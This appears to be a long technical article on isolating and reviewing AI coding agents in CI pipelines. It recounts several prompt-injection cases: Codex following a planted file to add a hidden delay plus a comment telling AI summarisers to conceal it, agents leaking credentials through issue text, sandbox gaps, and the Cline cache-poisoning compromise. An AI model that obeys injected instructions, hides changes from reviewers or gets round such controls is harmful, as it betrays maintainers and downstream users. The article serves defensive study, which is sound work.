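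Codex followed the instructions in the file. It added a five-minute delay to the program and a code comment with an instruction for AI summarisers not to mention it. The comment was meant to hide the change from whoever reviewed the pull request. Codex had no internet access during the task, but that didn't prevent the attack because it didn't need any.

NVIDIA acknowledges that the attacker could already run code through the library. According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, OpenAI concluded that the attack adds little to the existing risk of a compromised dependency. That is fair for this demonstration, since the library was part of the finished program and could have caused the delay directly. An attacker would gain more by compromising a testing tool that never ships to users. The tool could use the agent to change the product's source code, and the change would remain after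 someone removed the tool.

Several of the controls on outside contributions would miss this attack. The developer is a trusted author, so an author filter lets the run start. Removing Markdown files at checkout doesn't help, because the library creates its file later. A maintainer approving the run wouldn't see the file either, since it doesn't exist yet. The summary on NVIDIA's page recommends pinning dependencies to exact versions and watching instruction files for unexpected changes. A review job can also avoid installing a contributor's dependencies until the agent has finished, but then the agent can't do any review that depends on running the tests.

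## Isolating a CI agent from secrets, the network and direct writes

The defences that Isbarov and colleagues tested restrict an agent but leave it on the same machine as its keys. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system with the trust levels for issues, is designed on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes control the agent. The agent runs in a container without secrets, and its traffic goes through a firewall. The agent can request changes, but other jobs check the requests and make the changes after it has exited.

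Suppose the time-zone library's maintainers use this system for their fixing agent, and one of them has just added the `agent-ready` label to the bug report.

### One run, from the label to the pull request

The label starts a short job that checks whether the person who added it has the required role. A second job cleans the text of the event. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, this step disables @mentions, strips control characters, truncates very long text and blanks out links to unapproved domains. It also turns HTML tags into plain text, which makes an instruction in a hidden comment visible but doesn't stop it from reaching the model.

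A third job then checks out the repository, installs the project's tools and starts several containers, which are isolated environments on the same virtual machine. One runs the agent, and three others, which GitHub trusts, run the firewall, a proxy for the model and a gateway for other tools.

To fix code, the agent needs compilers, interpreters and the project's dependencies. GitHub gives it a read-only view of the host machine's files, with empty folders covering selected paths. GitHub chose this over installing a second copy of everything in the agent's container, partly because the firewall would then have to allow more download sites. The agent can run the Python that the job installed but can't alter it. The home and temporary folders are exceptions that the agent can write to. Maintainers should avoid setup steps that save a login in the home folder, since the agent might be able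 to read it.

The agent's container has no direct route to the internet. Its web traffic passes through the firewall, which checks each destination against an egress allowlist. The workflow's settings list the permitted domains, or ready-made groups of them, such as the Python package registries. The setup process drops its permission to change the network rules before it launches the agent, so the agent can't inherit it. If the agent tries to check a time-zone rule on a website that isn't listed, the request fails.

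Requests to the model go through the proxy, which holds the key. The key isn't in the agent's container, so the agent can't reveal it, but GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't distinguish between the agent and other code in the same container. So a malicious test script could presumably send its own requests and spend the project's money during the run.

The gateway holds the credentials for other tools and starts each MCP server in its own container. The workflow lists the operations each server may offer, so the GitHub server might let the agent read issues and search code but not delete a repository.

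When the agent has fixed the bug and run the tests, it asks for a pull request through another MCP server. The server checks that the request has the right fields, saves it to a file and reports success, although no pull request exists yet. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) provides temporary IDs so that one request can refer to an issue that another request will create. The agent exits before anything is written to GitHub, so it can't respond to a failed write or read the CI results for its own pull request.

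After the agent exits, the job removes known secrets from its output and passes the request and the code changes to a separate threat-detection job. If that job finds nothing wrong, another job, which has write permission, opens the pull request and adds a link to the run that produced it.

### Checking a staged write

Most of the checks are fixed rules, so their results don't depend on how persuasive the agent's text is. Only threat detection relies on a model by default.

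| Check | Decided by | What it does | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted types | Fixed rule | Allows only the kinds of change that the workflow names | The agent can't make a sensible change that nobody anticipated |
| Limits on number | Fixed rule | Caps each type, for example at three pull requests per run | One request too many can lose the whole batch |
| Permitted targets | Fixed rule | Keeps changes to the item that started the run and to the current repository, unless the settings allow more | Maintainers must list every other repository by its exact name |
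| Content cleaning | Fixed rule | Removes unsafe text and links to unlisted domains | Some useful links disappear |
| Secret removal | Fixed rule | Masks exact copies of the workflow's known secrets | Very little |
| Threat detection | Model | Looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code | Extra time and model use, and some false alarms |

The specification, a working draft from October, requires the write job to finish its fixed checks on a request before contacting GitHub. The job normally drops only the request that fails, but it rejects the whole batch if a number limit is exceeded. Each write job should have only the permissions it needs, so a job that creates issues can't change code.

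The rule on targets addresses the flaw in Google's issue sorter, which let the model choose which issue to change. Under this rule, the issue number comes from the triggering event unless the workflow's author explicitly lets the agent choose.

Secret removal is more limited. GitHub searches the run's output files for the exact values of secrets that the workflow refers to. This catches a key that the agent carelessly copies into a log, but misses a customer's password from a ticket or a key that the agent has encoded. GitHub also scans for text that looks like a credential, but rates that scan only "medium" because it misses unfamiliar formats. Keeping secrets out of the agent's container protects them much better than trying to recognise them in its output.

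GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes the model-based check, in which a second agent without write access receives the requested changes, the code patch and the original prompt. It answers yes or no for each of the three threats, and one "yes" blocks all the run's writes. The writes also stop if the detection job crashes or times out, which can happen with large patches. This keeps unchecked changes out, but a fault in the detector can stop useful work.

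By default, the detector uses the same AI engine as the agent, so the same argument might mislead both. A team can choose a different engine, add conventional security scanners, or use only the scanners. It can also turn detection off, which will be tempting after a few false alarms. GitHub gives no figures for how many attacks the detector catches, so teams shouldn't count on it to make up for a loose allowlist or a high limit.

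None of these checks can show that the time-zone fix is correct. GitHub acknowledges that an agent can produce plausible but inappropriate content while staying within its limits. For the first few weeks, a team could use GitHub's preview setting, "staged mode", which summarises the requested changes without making them.

### Running a vendor's action in an ordinary job

A vendor's agent action is quicker to set up, but its protections depend mostly on the vendor's harness. Claude Code Action, for example, can run shell commands in a sandbox with secrets removed from their environment. Microsoft explains that the action removes these secrets automatically when people without write access can trigger the workflow. The rest of the harness still runs on the same machine and needs the model key there.

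| | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Vendor's action in an ordinary job |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | In a separate proxy | On the runner, within the harness's reach |
| Credentials for other tools | In the gateway | Often in environment variables or configuration files |
| Network | Allowlist | Open by default on GitHub's runners |
| Changes to GitHub | Later jobs make them | The agent can make them during the run, if its token allows |
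| What a hijacked agent can do | Waste model credit, read what its tools expose and request permitted changes | Use any credential it can find and any permission on the job's token |

The ordinary job lets the agent push a commit, see whether CI passes and try again in the same run. Agentic Workflows is still a public preview, and its extra jobs take time. If an agent serves a small team on a private repository and reads only text written by colleagues, a vendor's action with a short list of tools may be good enough. For a public tracker, the container design is the better default.

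A team that uses a vendor's action can still separate the jobs. The agent's job gets a read-only repository token and saves its proposed change to a file. A second job runs the fixed checks before writing anything. This prevents the agent from writing to the repository directly, but the model key is harder to move out of the agent's job because the harness is normally designed to hold it.

### Three disclosures of 2026

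In April, security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed an attack pattern called "Comment and Control", which he developed with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University. It affected Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Text in an issue or pull request could lead each agent to reveal credentials from the machine it was running on.

GitHub protected its Copilot agent with a filter for secret variables, a secret scanner and a network firewall. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that Guan bypassed all three. Someone first had to assign the malicious issue to Copilot, so an outsider couldn't complete the attack alone. The credentials then left through GitHub, which the firewall had to allow because the agent worked there. An egress allowlist can't protect a secret if the agent can reach both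 the secret and a permitted place to publish it.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic classified the flaw as critical, blocked one tool and paid a $100 bounty. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to its agent's system prompt. GitHub paid $500 and called the problem a known architectural limitation. Guan objected that Anthropic and Google had left their agents with much the same access as before. He believes the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle, but he didn't try to fully bypass the fix.

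Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code Action's sandbox confined shell commands but not the built-in file-reading tool, which ran in the main process and could reach the model key. Microsoft reported this on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking the tool's access to sensitive system files. Microsoft published the details in June.

The fix came quickly, in six days, but it blocks only certain routes to the key and, as far as Microsoft's account shows, doesn't move the key elsewhere. A team should therefore ask where each tool runs, because the sandbox may cover only some of the agent's tools. A quick test may not show this. Microsoft's researchers had a model probe the action from outside for an hour and found nothing. They found the gap only after directing a model through the code.

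Novee Security, which builds agents for automated penetration testing, reported a wider set of flaws in July. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how Novee engineer Elad Meged tested agents on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories, in configurations that the vendors ship or recommend. Novee presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a single untrusted issue could compromise an automated workflow.

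The failures occurred at handoffs between components. In Anthropic's pipeline, one part of the harness classified a command as safe because the command only read data, and another part published the result. In Gemini CLI, the harness executed an action without enforcing a restriction the operator had configured. In Codex, a later stage could trust files that an earlier stage had left in a shared workspace, unless they were on the sandbox's list of protected paths.

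Anthropic fixed each reported flaw and paid for the report, but Meged kept finding new routes. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score and changed how Gemini CLI decides which folders and tools to trust. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Google/Gemini-Cli package* (2026) warns that this change may break existing unattended workflows. Meged says that some vendors have made meaningful improvements since his reports, but that the underlying assumption is still common across the industry.

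He proposes checking trust again wherever a component uses something, because an earlier "safe" decision may no longer hold there. For example, reading a private file can become harmful when another step posts the contents in a public comment. He recommends that teams already running an agent trace everything it can write or influence to the next stage with different privileges. The inventory's last question, about who or what trusts the output, is a good place to start.

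### The objection that fixes only move the gap

Meged argues that he learned from each of Anthropic's patches where the boundary had moved, and therefore where to look next. The attacks also became harder to detect with each round. If this always happens, adding another filter may make attacks harder to detect without reducing their number.

GitHub argues that no single layer has to be perfect, because each one limits the damage when another fails. The bypass of three Copilot protections is a fair reason to doubt this. But all three depended on controlling a secret that was still on the agent's machine, so one attack chain could defeat them together. Layers help more when each one takes something different away from the attacker.

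An attacker who completely controlled the time-zone library's fixing agent in Agentic Workflows would still have no model key to copy and no token that can push code. The agent could request a bad pull request, but a maintainer would have to merge it. Defeating the threat detector too would do little more than improve the chance of getting that request through. In an ordinary job with broad permissions, the same hijack might give the attacker a reusable key and direct write access.

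The objection therefore applies more strongly to fixes that block one tool, file or phrase than to a design that removes the credential. With that design, though, the trusted containers become the targets, and a flaw in the gateway or in the software that runs the containers could still expose everything. GitHub also excludes covert channels from its threat model. GitLost showed that a broad token can defeat the design without a container escape.

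GitHub's October specification shows that even this design leaves many handoffs between the agent and more trusted processes. An agent that reads strangers' text might save data in a cache that a more trusted run later loads, so GitHub keeps separate caches for different trust levels and lets data pass only from higher levels to lower ones. The agent can also write to the workspace from which a trusted process later pushes code, so GitHub limits which folders and repositories that process will accept. Both protections follow Meged's advice to check trust at the point of use. Most of this information comes from GitHub itself, though, and the Copilot case is a reason to wait for outside tests before assuming that all the protections hold.

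### Short-lived tokens, workload identity and agent accounts

Some credentials are unavoidable, but teams can make them less useful to a thief by giving them short lifetimes. Short lifetimes do little during a live attack, though, and all three disclosures involved agents that could reach credentials while a job was running.

Workload identity, which GitHub jobs get through OpenID Connect, replaces some stored keys with proof of which repository and workflow the job belongs to. But the cloud provider identifies only the job, and usually can't tell whether the agent or an ordinary script in that job made the request. If a workflow needs cloud access, a later job should request it after the agent's output has passed its checks.

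Where a stored key is unavoidable, Microsoft recommends a separate one for each workflow and environment, with the minimum permissions. It also advises monitoring each key at the provider and, where possible, setting alerts for new network addresses, traffic spikes and unfamiliar calls. Separate keys make those alerts more useful. If the time-zone labeller has its own key, a burst of requests at night stands out, and the maintainers can cancel the key without stopping the reviewer or anyone's editor.

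The agent should also have its own account or app identity on the services it uses. If it used a maintainer's personal token, it would have all of that person's access, and its actions would appear under their name. With a separate identity, the team can give the agent narrower permissions and revoke them without affecting the maintainer's access. The team still needs to limit what the agent can change, because a hijacked agent keeps its valid identity.

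GitHub's specification applies similar separation to outside services. Each service's credential stays in the step that uses it and can't be used for another service. The agent never receives any of these credentials, whether in its prompts, files or error messages.

### What GitHub has shipped from its roadmap

GitHub's March 2026 roadmap for Actions would extend several of these protections to ordinary jobs, but progress was uneven as of early November.

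| Planned feature | March target for public preview | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on who and what can start a workflow | Late June to late September | In public preview by July |
| Lock files for actions | Late June to late September | In public preview in October |
| Secrets tied to a branch, environment or workflow | Late June to late September | No apparent announcement |
| Network firewall for GitHub's runners | Late September to late December | No apparent announcement |

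GitHub announced the preview of the rules on starting workflows for enterprises, organisations and individual repositories. Griffiths, a developer advocate at GitHub, wrote about the lock files in a newsletter on 19 October. The lock files fix the exact version of every action a workflow uses, including the actions that those actions call, and a run stops if the code doesn't match. This protects an agent's workflow from a compromised action but doesn't restrict what the agent can do.

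The two features with no apparent announcement matter more for isolation. Besides scoping secrets, GitHub plans to stop letting everyone with write access manage them. Teams should check the status of both changes before designing a workflow around either.

The planned firewall would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so it should keep working even if an attacker gained full control of that machine. The Agentic Workflows firewall runs in a container on the same machine, so it depends more on the container software. GitHub plans to let teams record their runners' traffic and use it to write an allowlist before blocking anything.

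Some teams can already get similar control from Namespace, which supplies runners for GitHub Actions and offers egress allowlists as a finished feature. Namespace's *Changelog #21* lists a new dashboard of allowed and denied connections, grouped by domain. A team using a vendor's action could move its agent jobs to runners like these without rewriting the jobs for Agentic Workflows. The allowlist would still have to include GitHub and the model provider, so the team would also need to restrict the job's tokens.

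## Reviewing and merging code that an agent wrote

The time-zone library's fixing agent ends its run by opening a pull request. A bad fix can do users little harm until someone merges it, but then it will be in the next release. The repository's merge rules determine how much checking a fix gets before the merge, and most of those rules predate coding agents.

### Merge controls

Administrators can protect a branch by setting rules that people and programs must follow to change it. For the main branch, the usual rule is that every change must come through a pull request. Administrators can also require a minimum number of approvals and choose which tests must pass before anyone can merge.

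A CODEOWNERS file assigns parts of a repository to people or teams, and branch rules can require an owner's approval for any change to their part. An agent fixing a bug that gives the wrong day has good reason to edit the date function and its tests, but no obvious reason to edit a workflow. If it does edit one, someone who knows which secrets the workflow can use should review the change. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) recommends requiring approval from someone other than the author for changes to workflow and infrastructure folders. It also recommends turning off auto-merge for these folders, because auto-merge accepts a pull request as soon as the formal requirements are met. Instruction files should have an owner too, because they affect what every later agent does. The CODEOWNERS file also needs an owner, since a merged edit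 could remove the owner whose approval the next change would require.

Required tests catch many mistakes, but a wrong fix can pass if the agent has also edited the tests. Running the main branch's tests against the new code would catch that case. A pull request can also change the workflow that runs the tests, which Soualhi and Suleiman call circular verification. A passing result is then not independent evidence that the code works, because the pull request has changed how it is checked.

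### Default settings on GitHub and GitLab

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a branch in a single repository and can't reach other repositories. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* explains that the agent doesn't finalise changes itself. The table lists the defaults for this agent and for Copilot code review, GitHub's separate AI reviewer.

| Question | Default | What a team can change |
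|---|---|---|
| Does CI run on the agent's pull request? | Only after a person approves the run | Administrators can let it run automatically |
| Does the requester's approval count? | No, someone else must approve | The team can require more approvals |
| Does Copilot's review count as an approval? | No, it only comments | Administrators can let it approve, and limit this to certain files |
| Does Copilot's approval survive a new commit? | No | Someone can request a fresh review |

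Requiring approval before CI runs matters because running the tests means running the agent's unreviewed code. According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), Copilot is treated like an outside contributor to an open-source project. Nobody finds out whether the tests pass until a person clicks a button. In March, GitHub therefore let administrators skip this approval, but it warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access or reach secrets. Skipping approval is reasonable if the triggered workflows have a read-only token and no secrets. Otherwise, a person should look at the changes first, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises paying special attention to workflow files.

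GitLab has its own protected branches, code owners and approval rules, and can stop the author of a merge request (its name for a pull request) from approving it. The listed author may be a service account, so this helps only if the rule also covers whoever assigned the work to the agent. Pipeline access needs checking too, because GitLab's job token has the access of the person who started the pipeline. A team can test both in a few minutes by having its agent open a harmless merge request, checking whether a pipeline starts and in whose name, and then trying to approve the request from the account of the person who assigned the work.

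### Who may approve a change they asked for

Separation of duties means that nobody can approve their own change. It protects a project from a dishonest insider or a stolen account, and it gets a second person to look for honest mistakes.

Required review doesn't stop one person from merging code alone if whoever asks an agent for a change may also approve it. Someone with a stolen account could ask the agent for a back door, then approve the result. The history would show two parties, although one person controlled both. GitHub prevents this for Copilot by not counting the requester's approval.

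If a team's own bot account opens a pull request, the usual ban on approving your own work applies to the bot and may not cover the maintainer who instructed it. Requiring two people to approve the bot's pull requests ensures that at least one of them is not that maintainer.

These rules are hard for small projects to follow. If the time-zone library had only one active maintainer, nobody could give the second approval, and the maintainer would be tempted to let Copilot give it.

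### Whether a second agent is an independent reviewer

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026) describes a public preview in which Copilot's approval can count towards the required number of approvals. In August, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. The September announcement doesn't mention an exception for code that Copilot wrote, so a team that turns approvals on should test whether Copilot can approve its own agent's work.

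A second agent gives little protection against a stolen account if the same person can start both agents. Its value in catching mistakes depends on how often it misses the same things as the first. Suppose the author and the reviewer each miss a share *p* of flaws, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is then

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two reviewers each miss 30% of flaws, together they miss 9% when their misses are unrelated and 30% when their misses are identical. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 19.5%, so the second reviewer catches only about a third of the flaws that the first missed.

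Evidence from scientific peer review suggests that an AI reviewer adds more alongside a person than alongside another AI. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% for an AI and a human and 3.4% for two humans. The AI reviewers were still useful, since 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct. However, code is different from scientific papers, and agreement on criticisms doesn't directly measure shared blind spots.

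Using a different model for the review may reduce the overlap, but the two agents can still share instructions. Since June, Copilot's reviewer has automatically used the repository's AGENTS.md file (GitHub, 2026), which the coding agent may also have followed. If AGENTS.md wrongly states that the library stores every date in local time, the coding agent will write code on that assumption and the reviewer may well accept it.

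The pull request can also change the AI reviewer's instructions. GitHub says Copilot reads instruction files, including CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, from the branch under review so that people can test new guidance before merging it. This is convenient for a trusted team, but it exposes the reviewer to the config-file injection that corrupted reviews in GitInject. If Copilot's approvals are turned on, the same attack could produce a required approval as well as a misleading comment.

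An attacker who controls the agent that wrote the code can plant instructions for the agent reviewing it in code comments or the pull request's description. According to Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), GitHub launched a Max review tier on 30 November that combines several independent AI reviewers. Using several reviewers may well catch more bugs, but it won't help much against manipulation if they all read the same planted text.

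A second agent is a useful extra reviewer but a poor substitute for the one required human reviewer. A team that wants it to approve changes should start with documentation and still require a human owner to approve changes to code, workflows and instruction files. Repository administrators can set these limits by file path. Before relying on them, they should test them with a pull request that mixes files the agent may approve with files it may not.

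### What happened to review when output doubled

The case for letting AI approve pull requests rests mostly on a shortage of human reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized business-software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

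| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merge rate | 91% | 85% |

Output per active developer rose to 2.09 times the baseline. Because more people were also contributing, total volume rose to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and most of the extra work was approvals without comment.

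Because the volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, the percentages understate the increase in unreviewed code. The number of pull requests with no human review grew roughly ninefold. The number with a written human comment also rose, by about two-thirds, so reviewers were doing more work but covering a smaller share of the pull requests.

It is less certain how much of the increase came from AI. The study compares each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, with colleagues whose use didn't change as the control. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 usage levels. The raw doubling also includes company-wide trends. Developers chose when to adopt the tools. The company also had many new repositories and no limit on AI spending, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound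 for the industry.

### A team with fixed review hours

Suppose a team reviews 100 pull requests a month at 30 minutes each, which takes 50 hours. If its output grows by the same factor of 2.09, it will have 209 to review.

If reviewers split the same 50 hours evenly across all 209 pull requests, each one gets about 14 minutes. If the typical pull request also grows from 35 to 61 lines, the time per line falls from 51 seconds to 14. If reviewers still spend 30 minutes on each one, they finish 100 a month and the queue grows by 109 every month. Reviewing all of them at that pace would take about 105 hours.

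An AI reviewer can save some of this time by catching simple bugs first. But someone then has to read its comments and decide which are right, so the AI saves less time than you would expect from its coverage figures.

### Why flat revert rates don't settle quality

The company's revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the researchers estimate that reverts per developer still rose by a factor of 1.4, because pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

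A revert also requires someone to notice the problem and decide that undoing the change is the best response. A date wrong in only a few time zones might go unnoticed for months, and a developer might then correct it in a new pull request instead of reverting the change. He et al. looked for such corrections within one and two weeks of a merge. They did not find significantly more bug fixes after AI-written changes, but they could link the fixes only to the same author and repository, not to the same code. They also did not measure production incidents or whether the code was becoming harder to maintain.

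The merge rate is even weaker evidence. The researchers call it essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. Even if it had held steady, we could conclude little from it, because the review that decides what gets merged had become more lenient and more automated.

### How reviewers handled agents' security work

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, looked more closely at what reviewers let through. They used a keyword search and a language model to find 675 security-related pull requests among 33,596 by five coding agents in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. They then ran Semgrep, a tool that scans code for risky patterns, on each project before and after the change.

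Semgrep raised at least one new alert in 104 of the 675 (15.4%). The most common problem was an inefficient text-matching pattern, which an attacker can sometimes use to overload a program. Other problems were more serious, such as letting a user's input run as a system command.

Maintainers had merged 354 of the pull requests (52.4%), closed 219 without merging and left 102 open. The breakdown by agent implies that about 14% of the merged pull requests had new alerts, compared with 13% of the rejected ones, so the alerts made almost no difference to whether a pull request was merged. Maintainers gave no reason for 38.8% of rejections, and another 12.3% were closed for inactivity.

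These figures don't show that 14% of the merged changes were dangerous, because Semgrep raises false alarms and a maintainer may have looked at a flagged line and rightly accepted it. The scan also misses many real flaws. The study has no human-written pull requests for comparison, and all of its data predate August 2025. The researchers checked whether the language model had selected pull requests that didn't belong, but not whether it had left out security work. Still, making a scanner a required check would at least make someone look at an alert before merging, and Rabbi and colleagues recommend using such checks to direct attention to the riskiest changes.

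### When a change includes deployment files

Soualhi and Suleiman studied pull requests that change application code and infrastructure files together, such as a new feature plus the workflow that deploys it. Their October 2026 study covers 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, drawn from the AIDev and MOSAIC-3M datasets. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both kinds of file.

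Mixed changes tend to be larger, and size alone could explain why they merge more slowly. To allow for this, the researchers paired each mixed change with a code-only change that came from the same agent and touched a similar number of application files. The pairs also matched on programming language, part of the codebase and whether the change included tests. This produced 687 pairs from AIDev and 80 from MOSAIC-3M.

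The two datasets give different results on delay and on whether infrastructure files attract more scrutiny. In AIDev, mixed changes took a median of 16.6 hours to merge, compared with 3.5 hours for their partners, but in MOSAIC-3M there was no significant difference. With infrastructure files, the rate of formal review rose from 47.5% to 53.1% in AIDev but fell from 52.5% to 36.2% in MOSAIC-3M, where the sample was small.

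In the AIDev dataset, 43.1% of mixed changes merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, as did 56.2% in the MOSAIC-3M dataset. These changes typically merged within about half an hour. Among comparable human-written changes in MOSAIC-3M, 19% merged without a comment or review from anyone else.

A separate comparison covered all kinds of pull requests from outside contributors without write access. Reviewers looked at 82.7% of people's pull requests and 63.6% of agents'. After adjusting for size and popularity, the researchers estimated that the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents. This figure is much larger than the gap of 19 percentage points because it compares odds, not percentages.

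A silent merge doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a maintainer can read a change without commenting, and the person who ran the agent may have checked its work before opening the pull request. The study also leaves out rejected changes, so it can't show how often maintainers stopped a bad one. Matching makes the comparison fairer but can't account for unrecorded differences, such as how hard the task was, so the word "causal" in the paper's title is a little strong. The agents are also more than a year old. Still, reviewers don't seem to reliably give infrastructure files extra attention, which is a good reason to enforce owner approval on those files.

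### Reading every line or scaling review by risk

Requiring a person to read every line is simple, keeps people familiar with the code, and avoids having to predict which changes are dangerous. This is the better rule for the time-zone library, which might merge a few agent-written fixes a month.

At 209 pull requests a month, reviewers are likely to follow the rule only as a formality. He and colleagues' study of one company suggests that people under pressure keep clicking "approve" but stop commenting. The researchers recommend deciding in advance which changes can merge without a human review, then monitoring which code people no longer read.

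A team that scales review by risk spends more of its limited hours on the changes that could do the most damage. In the data from Soualhi and Suleiman, roughly a tenth of agents' pull requests touched infrastructure. Suppose the team with 50 hours has the same mix and gives each of those 21 pull requests 45 minutes. Another 21 change only documentation and get only an AI review. The other 167 get about 12 minutes each, compared with 14 under an even split. Infrastructure changes get three times as much attention and ordinary changes lose two minutes each, which is a good trade. But 12 minutes is still a short review, and scaling by risk doesn't make up the missing hours.

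A pull request can also be put in the wrong category. File paths reliably identify a workflow, but not an ordinary-looking function that handles passwords. An attacker would aim for whichever category gets the least attention. A team can reduce this problem by moving a pull request up a category when a scanner raises an alert or the change adds a dependency, and by having a person read a random sample of the pull requests in the lowest category.

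GitHub (2026) makes a similar argument for its AI reviewer, which uses a stronger model for complex or security-sensitive code. In June, administrators set the review level for a whole repository, but people can now also set it for each pull request. A more thorough AI review is worth paying for on a risky change, but risky changes are also the ones most worth a person's time.

A team can also limit how many pull requests its agents open. GitHub Agentic Workflows caps the number per run, and a team could set a monthly limit based on its review hours. If reviewers can properly check 100 pull requests a month, the agents' remaining tickets can wait until the next month.

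## Separating agent jobs from release jobs

Merge rules control which source code reaches the main branch, but a release job may also use files that never went through a pull request. It might restore saved dependencies, download the output of another job or run on a machine that another job has used. If an agent's job can write to any of these, a hijacked agent can alter a release without a publishing credential or a merged pull request.

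### What separate jobs can share

A cache keeps files such as downloaded dependencies so that later runs start faster. Khan explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that any GitHub workflow running on the default branch could read and write the same cache, even if its file contained nothing about caching. GitHub calls it cache poisoning when a job with few privileges saves a malicious file to the cache and a job with more privileges later runs it.

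A build artefact is a file that one job saves for another to download. If a release job publishes an artefact that the agent's job built, the release depends on everything the agent did to the compiler, the dependencies and the source files on the machine that built it. A matching checksum shows only that the artefact didn't change after the agent's job saved it.

A job on an organisation's own runner may leave its workspace (the folder that holds the repository and build files), altered tools and background programs in place for the next job.

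Credentials can overlap too. A token labelled "nightly", meant for the test builds a project publishes every night, may also be able to publish the production version.

### The Cline compromise

In December 2025, the team behind the coding agent Cline added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. The job's access otherwise looked limited, since it ran on a fresh machine, could edit issues but not push code, and held no publishing token.

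The workflow that ran Claude on issues held no publishing tokens, but it shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which did. An instruction in an issue's title could lead Claude to run an outsider's code, and that code could save malicious files in the cache for the release workflow to restore and run. GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite a cache entry, but it deletes older entries when the cache is full, so an attacker could fill the cache to force out the existing entries and then save malicious replacements.

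The nightly tokens had the same publishing permissions as the production tokens. Khan found that the two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tied tokens to the publisher, not to a single extension. On npm, the registry for JavaScript packages, Cline published nightly and production versions of its command-line tool under one package name. Cline told Khan that its production release workflow required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with a nightly token could publish without using that workflow.

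The timeline combines Rizwan's and Khan's accounts with OSV's advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) and an outside investigation, Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow | Rizwan |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately; his follow-ups over the next five weeks also get no useful reply | Khan |
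| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with an injected title in Cline's real repository | Bargury |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release runs fail in a way that suggests cache poisoning | Khan |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials, but deletes the wrong npm token | Rizwan |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and he passes this on | Khan |
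| 11 February | Cline replies that it has replaced all its publishing credentials | Khan |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone uses the remaining npm token to publish Cline 2.3.0 | Rizwan |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 | OSV |
| 17 February, 19:30 | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated | OSV |

Cline had checked its work on npm's token page for the organisation, but the exposed token didn't appear there, so the page showed no active tokens. Cline now tests whether the old credential still works, which takes a minute and would have prevented the unauthorised release.

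The bad version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added install script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline audited its releases across all its distribution channels from 21 December onwards and found no other unauthorised versions.

### What the researcher showed and what the attacker did

Khan tested the injection on his own copy of the repository, where Claude ran his code on every attempt. He says he did no overt testing on Cline's repository, in an update reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. He demonstrated the first step of the attack and inferred the rest from Cline's workflow files and his earlier research using the same cache technique.

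The evidence about the real attacker is less complete. Bargury, who used an AI agent for the investigation, recovered the deleted issue of 28 January from a public archive of GitHub activity. Its wording closely followed a test that Khan had left visible in his public copy. This attack on the real repository came 12 days before Khan published his article, so the article can't have prompted it.

Bargury is highly confident that the same person published version 2.3.0, but this is an inference. The archive shows the issue but not the token theft, and some of the attacker's files are gone. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody had publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Cline's post-mortem says an attacker could have used the cache route, whereas The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attacker did use it. The failed nightly runs make the cache route the most likely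 explanation, but the published evidence doesn't prove it.

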